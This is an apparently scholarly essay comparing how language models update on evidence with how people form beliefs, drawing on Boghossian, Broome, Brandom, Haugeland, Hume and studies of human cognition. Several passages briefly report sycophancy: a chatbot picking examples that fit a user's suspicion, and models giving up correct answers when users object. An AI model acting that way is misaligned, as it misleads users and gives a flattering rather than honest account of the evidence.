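The imitation result also weakens a common inference about people. If a model with no stake in a verdict can update like someone who has one, the same pattern in a person's beliefs doesn't show that she had a motive. She may have started with different credences, or she may be slow to change her mind about everything.

Her evidence may also have misled her. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a perfectly Bayesian user who tells a chatbot what she suspects and receives examples chosen to fit her suspicion. She takes them for a fair sample, so each one makes her more confident but no closer to the truth. This can happen even if she doesn't want the suspicion to be true. Tom's mother could be in the same position if her friends kindly tell her only the stories in which he was honest.

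People, too, may sometimes change their attitudes without discomfort driving them. According to *A theoretical review of the Proteus effect*, psychologists came to accept that self-perception theory and dissonance theory explain somewhat different cases. Self-perception theory fits people whose attitudes were initially vague, who may infer what they think from what they did, while dissonance theory fits people whose actions clearly contradict a definite belief.

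But the models' successful imitation doesn't show that people lack a motive. The models followed the equation because researchers had put it in the prompt, whereas nobody gave Tom's mother an equation to follow. There is also evidence for motives in people beyond the pattern of their beliefs. Lehr and colleagues note that psychologists link this kind of attitude change in people to arousal and discomfort.

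We could ask what the mother would have concluded about a nephew she has known as long and trusts as much, but whose honesty matters less to her. If she would have concluded from the same papers that he had copied, then neither her prior knowledge nor a general reluctance to change her mind explains why she believes in the tutor.

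## What separates mechanical updating from human belief formation

Learned habits explain most of what happens when a language model gives way to a user or sticks to its first answer. People have habits too, and they form many beliefs without deciding to or noticing, so a model's habits don't show that it merely updates, as a spam filter does, while people form beliefs. A feature separates human belief formation from mechanical updating only if machines lack it and people always have it. Most of the features that philosophers have proposed fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

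A mechanic starts a customer's car, hears a knock that quickens with the engine, and concludes that a bearing has worn out. A program trained on engine recordings receives the same sound and raises its probability of a worn bearing from 0.1 to 0.8. Both diagnoses are right, so any difference must lie in how the mechanic and the program reached them.

### Taking the evidence to support the conclusion

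Boghossian (2019), in *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*, argues that the mechanic infers her conclusion only if she takes the knock to support it and draws it for that reason. He calls this the taking condition, and it is meant to rule out mere association. He imagines a depressive who, whenever he thinks he is having fun, then thinks that there is so much suffering in the world. The content of the first thought causes the second, so inference must require more than this kind of causation. Requiring the first thought to be good evidence for the second wouldn't solve the problem, because people also make bad inferences. Boghossian concludes that the depressive isn't inferring because he doesn't take his own enjoyment to show anything about suffering.

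The condition also explains two odd facts about inference. It would be very strange to say, "The engine knocks, so a bearing has gone, but that's a bad inference," because the end of the sentence denies what "so" conveyed. And hardly anyone could infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the axioms of arithmetic, even carelessly, because they can't see the axioms as supporting the theorem without the long proof in between. But an engineer could wire a machine to output the theorem whenever it received the axioms. Boghossian considers this contrast crucial, because a hard-wired transition can link any input to any output and doesn't need a thinker's approval.

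An experienced mechanic may think "bearing" the moment she hears the knock, with no sense of weighing anything. Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, calls this "System 1.5" reasoning because it falls between Daniel Kahneman's System 1, which is automatic, and System 2, which is effortful. He thinks that taking occurs here too, but tacitly. Someone who learned to unlock her phone by following instructions soon does it while thinking about other things. The instructions still guide her, as she discovers when the phone doesn't respond and she tries to recall them.

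### The tortoise's regress

Taking can't just be one more belief to reason from. In 1895, Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, imagined a tortoise who accepts two steps of a proof by Euclid but refuses to accept the conclusion. The mechanic could have the same trouble with an apprentice:

- (A) If an engine knocks in time with its speed, a bearing has worn out.
- (B) This engine knocks in time with its speed.
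- (Z) A bearing in this engine has worn out.

The apprentice accepts A and B but not Z. The mechanic persuades him to accept C, the claim that if A and B are true, then Z is true. He writes it down but still doesn't accept Z, because he hasn't accepted that if A, B and C are true, then Z is true. Every claim she adds needs another to connect it with the conclusion. In Carroll's dialogue, Achilles has nearly filled his notebook when the narrator returns after some months, and the tortoise counts a thousand and one steps so far.

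If every inference required a prior judgement that it was sound, nobody could make one. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, discusses two regresses that Boghossian himself raised for his view that a thinker must take her premises to support her conclusion. If this taking is a belief, it needs its own justification, and if only another inference could provide that, the thinker would have to make infinitely many inferences before she started. Boghossian avoids this regress by treating taking as an intuition, a conscious impression that doesn't need justifying. But the thinker still has to apply the intuition. When a mechanic hears a knock and has the intuition that it supports her diagnosis, moving from these to the diagnosis looks like a further inference, which would need an intuition of its own.

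Boghossian answers by comparing her to a tennis player who intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to his left. Boghossian thinks the player acts on this intention without inferring anything. Smithies objects that the player must also believe that the ball is coming to his left, and that combining this belief with the intention has the form of an inference. For a comparison with machines, it hardly matters who is right. Whether the player applies his intention without reasoning or makes an inference without first judging it to be sound, he takes the last step blindly, to use Wittgenstein's word. Kearl's Tia likewise has to get from "if the first 99 balls are black, so is the last" to expecting a black ball, without a further belief that she should.

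Some updating must therefore be blind in people too, and Smithies thinks a lot of it is. A toddler who hears the front door open and says "Dada!" seems to have inferred that her father is home, although she has no concept of one thing supporting another. Someone may go to bed wondering whether a friend will cancel a bike ride because of the forecast, and wake up knowing that the friend will cancel. Boghossian seems forced to deny that the toddler makes an inference, and he would probably say that the sleeper had an intuition. Smithies replies that the sleeper's knowledge depends on what she already knew about the forecast and her friend, which is hard to explain unless she inferred that the friend would cancel.

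Others also doubt the taking condition. *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) cites Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, who hold that taking is explicit only in especially rich inferences. Wright (2012) concludes that philosophers should drop the condition altogether.

### Conclusions that seem right

Broome (2012), in *Comments on Boghossian*, proposes a weaker condition that avoids the regress. On his account, reasoning is following a rule, and someone follows a rule if she is disposed to respond in a certain way and to have that response seem right to her. Seeming right is an attitude, not a feeling, and it includes openness to correction. A woman who says that nine sixes are 54 recognizes that checking might show her to be wrong, whereas if she picks 54 as a random number, there is nothing to check. Broome (2016), in *Responses*, also gives an example in which one belief causes another without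 reasoning. Someone sees the sun setting behind a tree on a hilltop and suddenly remembers that a building once stood there.

One worry, from Wittgenstein, is that whatever seems right to someone will be right, which leaves no rule for her to follow or break. Broome answers with the example of someone who adds up a long column of figures five times and gets 4,318 four times and 4,308 once. Her way of adding, however eccentric, has a stable result, and by that standard 4,308 was a slip even though it seemed right at the time. She also doesn't need to think she *ought* to follow the rule. People who avoid stepping on the lines in the pavement follow a rule without necessarily thinking they have any reason to.

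We can apply Broome's test to machines. The engine program outputs 0.8 and cannot recheck it. A language model that reasons in writing can redo a sum, get a different total and replace the old one. Researchers can also run it many times to find its stable answer, but stability isn't enough, since a loaded die also has a most frequent result. The model must change its answer because checking exposed a mistake, and the evidence that models do this is mixed. Models that wrote "wait" mostly proposed the same answer again, and many models have given up correct answers because a user objected. Still, Broome's account doesn't exclude machines in principle. He accepts that processes outside our control determine what seems right to us, just as they determine the exact movements of our fingers when we sign a letter.

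Broome suggests that we could treat the disposition to reason as an implicit belief that the premises support the conclusion. He doesn't insist on this, because the disposition lacks some typical features of belief, such as a readiness to say so. Language models, by contrast, readily write that the evidence supports a conclusion, but researchers have yet to show that such sentences guide the models' answers.

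### Answering for what one believes

Wilfrid Sellars argued in 1956 that when we say someone knows something, we place her in what he called the logical space of reasons, in which people justify what they say, rather than just describing her. Robert Brandom developed the idea by comparing a person with a parrot that squawks "red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot might be as reliable as the person, but iron also reliably rusts when it gets wet. A person who says "that's red" also commits herself to its being coloured and not being green. Others may ask what entitles her to say so, and she can lose that entitlement. According to *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024), Brandom thinks that the links between such claims reflect social norms and the way people actually infer, and that formal logic comes later.

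Suppose a customer asks a mechanic why she blames a bearing for a knocking noise, and she answers that the knock speeds up with the engine. If he then removes a loose heat shield and the knock stops, she has to withdraw her diagnosis or explain why it still stands. Muhammad, in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, treats this obligation as part of giving a reason. A program that diagnoses engines has no such obligation, so it no more gives reasons than a parrot does.

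A language model can give reasons for a diagnosis and will probably withdraw it if the customer mentions the heat shield. Muhammad asks whether such explanations are really part of the practice of giving reasons or only "reason-shaped prose". One sign that they are part of it would be that the model also revises whatever depended on the diagnosis, such as its repair estimate. Models can also be too quick to abandon a claim when challenged, as the ones Sokol and colleagues tested were. A model's commitments also usually end with the conversation, because it isn't held to them in a new one.

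People don't always know what led them to a belief either. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers chose which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but they explained their choice by its quality and denied that its position had influenced them. Boghossian discusses Mark Richard's example of someone who suddenly becomes convinced that two men he knows from conventions are sleeping together, but can't say what evidence convinced him.

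A defender of Sellars could reply that these people are still subject to the demand for reasons, even when they fail to meet it. That is true, but we can make the same demand of a machine, and how well the machine responds is then a matter of degree.

### Having something at stake

John Haugeland complained in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn. He later argued that people can think about objects, rather than merely respond to them, because they refuse to tolerate results that should be impossible. If a mechanic pours four litres of oil into an empty engine and then drains five, she can't just write down the figures. She checks the jug and looks for coolant in the oil, and if she finds no explanation, she may have to give up something she believed about engines.

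Brian Cantwell Smith, in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), distinguishes reckoning from judgement. Reckoning is calculation with representations, which AI systems often do superbly. Judgement requires a thinker who also cares whether the representations fit the world and defers to the world when they don't. Smith thinks no existing system has judgement in this sense.

Smith's claim is plausible but unproven. Some experiments fit his description well. In one, most search agents kept querying a tool whose results they had called useless. But nobody seems to have run a test like the one with the iced-up wind gauge, which would come closer to the case of the oil.

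People don't seem to care about all their beliefs either. A commuter who glances at a departure board comes to believe that his train leaves from platform 4 without really making a judgement. Haugeland could say that the commitment lies in the background, and that the commuter would be disturbed if every board in the station showed a different platform. This is a fair reply, but it also means that we can't find the commitment in a single change of belief, whether in a person or in a machine.

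People have a stake in being right that language models lack. An animal that is wrong too often about food or predators dies. Developers may withdraw an inaccurate model, but as far as anyone can tell, the model has no needs that go unmet. This is a difference of kind, though philosophers disagree about whether a thinker must have such needs to believe anything or to want the truth.

### What updating takes for granted

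Another proposal goes back to David Hume, who asked how anyone comes to think that one event *makes* another happen. When one billiard ball hits another, we see the second ball move, but we don't see anything that forces it to move. After many similar cases, our minds go from perceiving the first event to expecting the second. Hume thought that we feel this transition, and that our idea of a necessary connection comes from that feeling.

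Bayes' rule can describe how the expectation grows stronger, but *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (Wu, 2026) argues that the rule leaves three other conditions unexplained. The learner must have acquired the causal idea whose probability changes, which Wu calls experiential grounding. She must be able to compare cases in the relevant respect and use what she has learned (general organization). And she must believe the result rather than merely suppose it.

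An example from Richard Jeffrey illustrates grounding. Someone who looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight revises her probabilities that it is green, blue or violet. An updating rule can spread this change through her other credences, but it can't explain how she came to understand "violet".

A model that has learned about engines only from text relies entirely on reports, which can misrepresent how common things are. For example, people seldom write that a banana is yellow. Wu cites a study in which text-only models' estimates of the colours of objects matched the frequencies in text more closely than they matched human judgements. Such a model could still have an idea of causation. On Hume's view, an idea of necessity acquired in one domain can be applied in any other, so a model could in principle have acquired it from a felt passage between words. Wu regards whether a model feels anything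 of the kind as an open question that success at updating can't settle.

Wu constructs two simple programs to show why general organization is a separate condition. A hidden switch is equally likely to be off or on. When it is off, the correct response to a digit, 0 or 1, is the same digit, and when it is on, the correct response is the other digit. A single worked example reveals the setting. Both programs then update their probability that the switch is on from 0.5 to 0 if it is off or 1 if it is on, and both report this probability accurately. But only one program uses it to choose responses. The other always repeats the digit it receives, so it is wrong whenever the switch is on.

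Language models fall somewhere between these programs. Wu cites experiments in which models learned facts linking a name to a description, then often failed when questioned in the opposite direction. People fail in similar ways, as the question about Moses and the Ark shows, so this too is a difference of degree.

Wu points out that a scientist can make accurate predictions from a theory she thinks is false. Her correct probabilities don't show what she believes, just as the engineer's calculations didn't show what she believed about her cable.

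Hume's condition is controversial even for people. The psychologist Patricia Cheng treats general assumptions about causes as innate. In an experiment by Alan Leslie and Stephanie Keeble, infants responded differently to a reversal of roles depending on whether one object seemed to launch another or the second object moved only after a delay. This suggests that people organize events into something like cause and effect very early, though Wu doubts that it amounts to an idea of necessity. Hume also allowed that a conviction can outlast the impressions that produced it, so even on his view the mechanic doesn't need to feel anything when she hears this particular knock.

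### How automatic human belief formation is

The clearest cases of automatic belief formation come from perception. Hermann von Helmholtz proposed in the nineteenth century that vision depends on unconscious inferences, and many psychologists now model these as Bayesian. In 2002, Marc Ernst and Martin Banks asked people to judge the height of a ridge that they could both see and feel. Let v and t be the heights according to vision and touch, and let σᵥ and σₜ be the typical errors of each. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the best estimate is:

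(v/σᵥ² + t/σₜ²) / (1/σᵥ² + 1/σₜ²)

Suppose vision indicates 55 mm with a typical error of 1 mm, and touch indicates 50 mm with a typical error of 2 mm. The best estimate is then 54 mm. If a blurred view raises the typical error of vision to 4 mm, the best estimate falls to 51 mm. When Ernst and Banks made the visual display noisier, people relied more on touch, by almost exactly the amount given by the formula, without consciously calculating it.

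Boghossian doesn't count such processes as inference in his sense. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, the arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even to someone who has measured them. We don't hold her responsible for how the lines look to her. But people normally believe what they see, so many human beliefs come from a process about as mechanical as the engine program's.

Understanding a sentence may also be enough to make people accept it, at least briefly. Descartes thought that people first understand a claim and then decide whether to accept it, while Spinoza thought that they accept a claim as they understand it and need further effort to reject it. In 1990, Daniel Gilbert, Douglas Krull and Patrick Malone tested Spinoza's view by showing people supposed definitions of Hopi words, such as "a monishna is a star". The researchers told participants after each definition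 whether it was true or false, and sometimes interrupted them with another task. The interruptions led people to remember false statements as true, but not true statements as false. In a later study by Gilbert and others, people read crime reports in which some details were marked as false. When the false details made the crime sound worse, distracted readers recommended longer prison sentences.

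Later research has narrowed the claim. Someone who learns that a monishna is *not* a star has learned almost nothing about monishnas, so she has little to remember. Uri Hasson and others found in 2005 that interruptions didn't have this effect when it was informative to learn that a statement was false. Tobias Richter and others found in 2009 that people could reject statements even while distracted if they had relevant knowledge, as most of us do about whether soap is edible. So people probably don't accept everything they read, even for a moment, but they seem to accept a good deal that they have no ready reason to doubt.

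People also make systematic mistakes when they weigh evidence deliberately. In *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (1992), Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky described a coin that lands on one of its sides three times out of five when someone spins it. They gave people the results of different numbers of spins and asked how confident they were that the coin favoured heads. If both sides are equally likely to be the favoured one at the start, each head multiplies the odds on heads by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After h heads and t tails, the odds are:

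1.5^(h − t)

If a coin lands on one side 60% of the time, and that side is equally likely to be heads or tails, three heads in three spins give odds of about 3.4 to 1 that it favors heads, or a probability of 0.77. Nineteen heads in thirty-three spins give odds of about 7.6 to 1, or 0.88, but people tend to be more confident after the shorter series. Griffin and Tversky concluded that people focus on the strength of evidence (here, the proportion of heads) and neglect its weight (the number of spins). This makes them overconfident when a small sample is extreme and underconfident when a large one is moderate. Language models depart from the ideal less predictably, since how much they update on a set of spins can depend on whether they read it as a record or a summary.

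People also forget their evidence and keep the conclusion. Gilbert Harman argued in *Change in View* (1986) that we rarely keep track of our original reasons, and that remembering them all would clutter our minds. As a result, a belief can survive after the evidence for it has been discredited. In an experiment by Lee Ross and others, students tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and were then given scores. The researchers later admitted that they had made the scores up, but students given high scores still rated their own ability higher than students given low scores did.

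Boghossian thinks that a belief keeps its original basis even when the believer has forgotten it. Otherwise, he argues, a long proof could not give someone the same kind of knowledge as a short one, because she has to rely on memory for the earlier steps. But this is a claim about what justifies a belief, and forgetting still affects whether someone revises it. If a mechanic believes that a certain make of car has weak bearings, but forgets which article she got this from, she won't give up the belief when the magazine retracts the article. Language models also hold answers without a record of the evidence for them, but they can reread evidence that appears in the current conversation.

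The mechanic can remember her conclusion for years. A language model's conclusion outlasts the conversation only through further training or a saved note, which is more like an old diary than a memory. This is a difference in kind between people and language models as developers now deploy them. But people with severe amnesia, who forget what they have learned within minutes, still form beliefs, so belief doesn't require a lasting memory of conclusions.

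### Which differences are differences of kind

| Proposed difference | In machines | In people | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging that the evidence supports the conclusion | Language models write such judgements, but it is unclear whether these guide the answer | Not always, because of the regress | Unproven |
| Openness to checking | Absent in the engine program, partial in models that reason in writing | Usual in reasoning | Degree |
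| Answering for a claim | Partial, and mostly within one conversation | Expected, but people often misreport their reasons | Degree |
| Using updated probabilities in other tasks | Uneven | Uneven, though generally better | Degree |
| Caring whether beliefs fit the world | Little evidence either way | Not obvious for every belief | Unproven |
| A felt passage from cause to effect | Unknown | Disputed | Unproven |
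| Needs that false beliefs can frustrate | None known in language models | Always | Kind |
| Conclusions that stay in memory | Only through further training or saved notes | Usual, but not in severe amnesia | Kind, for present models |

The two differences of kind concern the thinker's needs and what happens to a conclusion after it is reached, rather than the step from evidence to conclusion. Both matter a good deal when we ask whether a system is responsible for its beliefs.

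### Responsibility for belief

Responsibility is Boghossian's main reason for insisting on the taking condition. We can criticize the mechanic for reasoning badly but not for a thought that merely popped into her head, and he thinks this makes sense only if reasoning is something she does. Richard disagrees. A vice president for quality control is responsible for the widgets her factory makes, although she never works on the assembly line. Similarly, someone may be responsible for a conclusion that reaches her through processes she can't observe, because she can review and reject it. Boghossian replies that this makes the person responsible for the belief but not for the reasoning. He adds that a man who doesn't know he is colour-blind isn't irrational when he misjudges colours.

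Even if Boghossian is right about reasoning, Richard's weaker notion seems to be enough for belief. It also fits Smithies's view that responsibility requires the capacity to reflect on one's reasons and adjust one's beliefs accordingly. Toddlers and dogs lack this capacity, so they aren't responsible for the inferences they make. A machine could therefore infer things, and even believe them, without being responsible for its beliefs.

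The ability to review a belief is a better basis for responsibility than the ability to choose it. Roeber, in *Evidence, Judgment, and Belief at Will*, defends a limited power to choose what to believe. Suppose you are walking towards a brown object in a distant tree that may be a bird or a plastic bag. As you approach, the evidence gradually improves, and at some point it may support believing that the object is a bird and suspending judgement equally well. Roeber argues that if you think you have reached that point and feel no pull either way, nothing prevents you from believing at will. But even if he is right, such moments are unusual, and we hold people responsible for many beliefs that they formed in other ways.

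The engine program can't review its output. A language model that reasons in writing can, to some extent, though it may change its answer too easily when criticized. But when we hold someone responsible, we also expect criticism to have a lasting effect. A customer who complains to the mechanic about a wrong diagnosis can reasonably expect her to listen more carefully next time, partly because she will lose his business if she doesn't. If he complains to a language model, the effect usually ends with the conversation.

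Developers can make a lasting difference because they can inspect the model's errors and retrain it. They are in the position of Richard's vice president. For now, they and anyone who relies on the model's answers without checking them bear most of the responsibility for its mistakes. A system could more plausibly share that responsibility if it tracked its own mistakes and, unprompted, checked similar conclusions more carefully afterwards.
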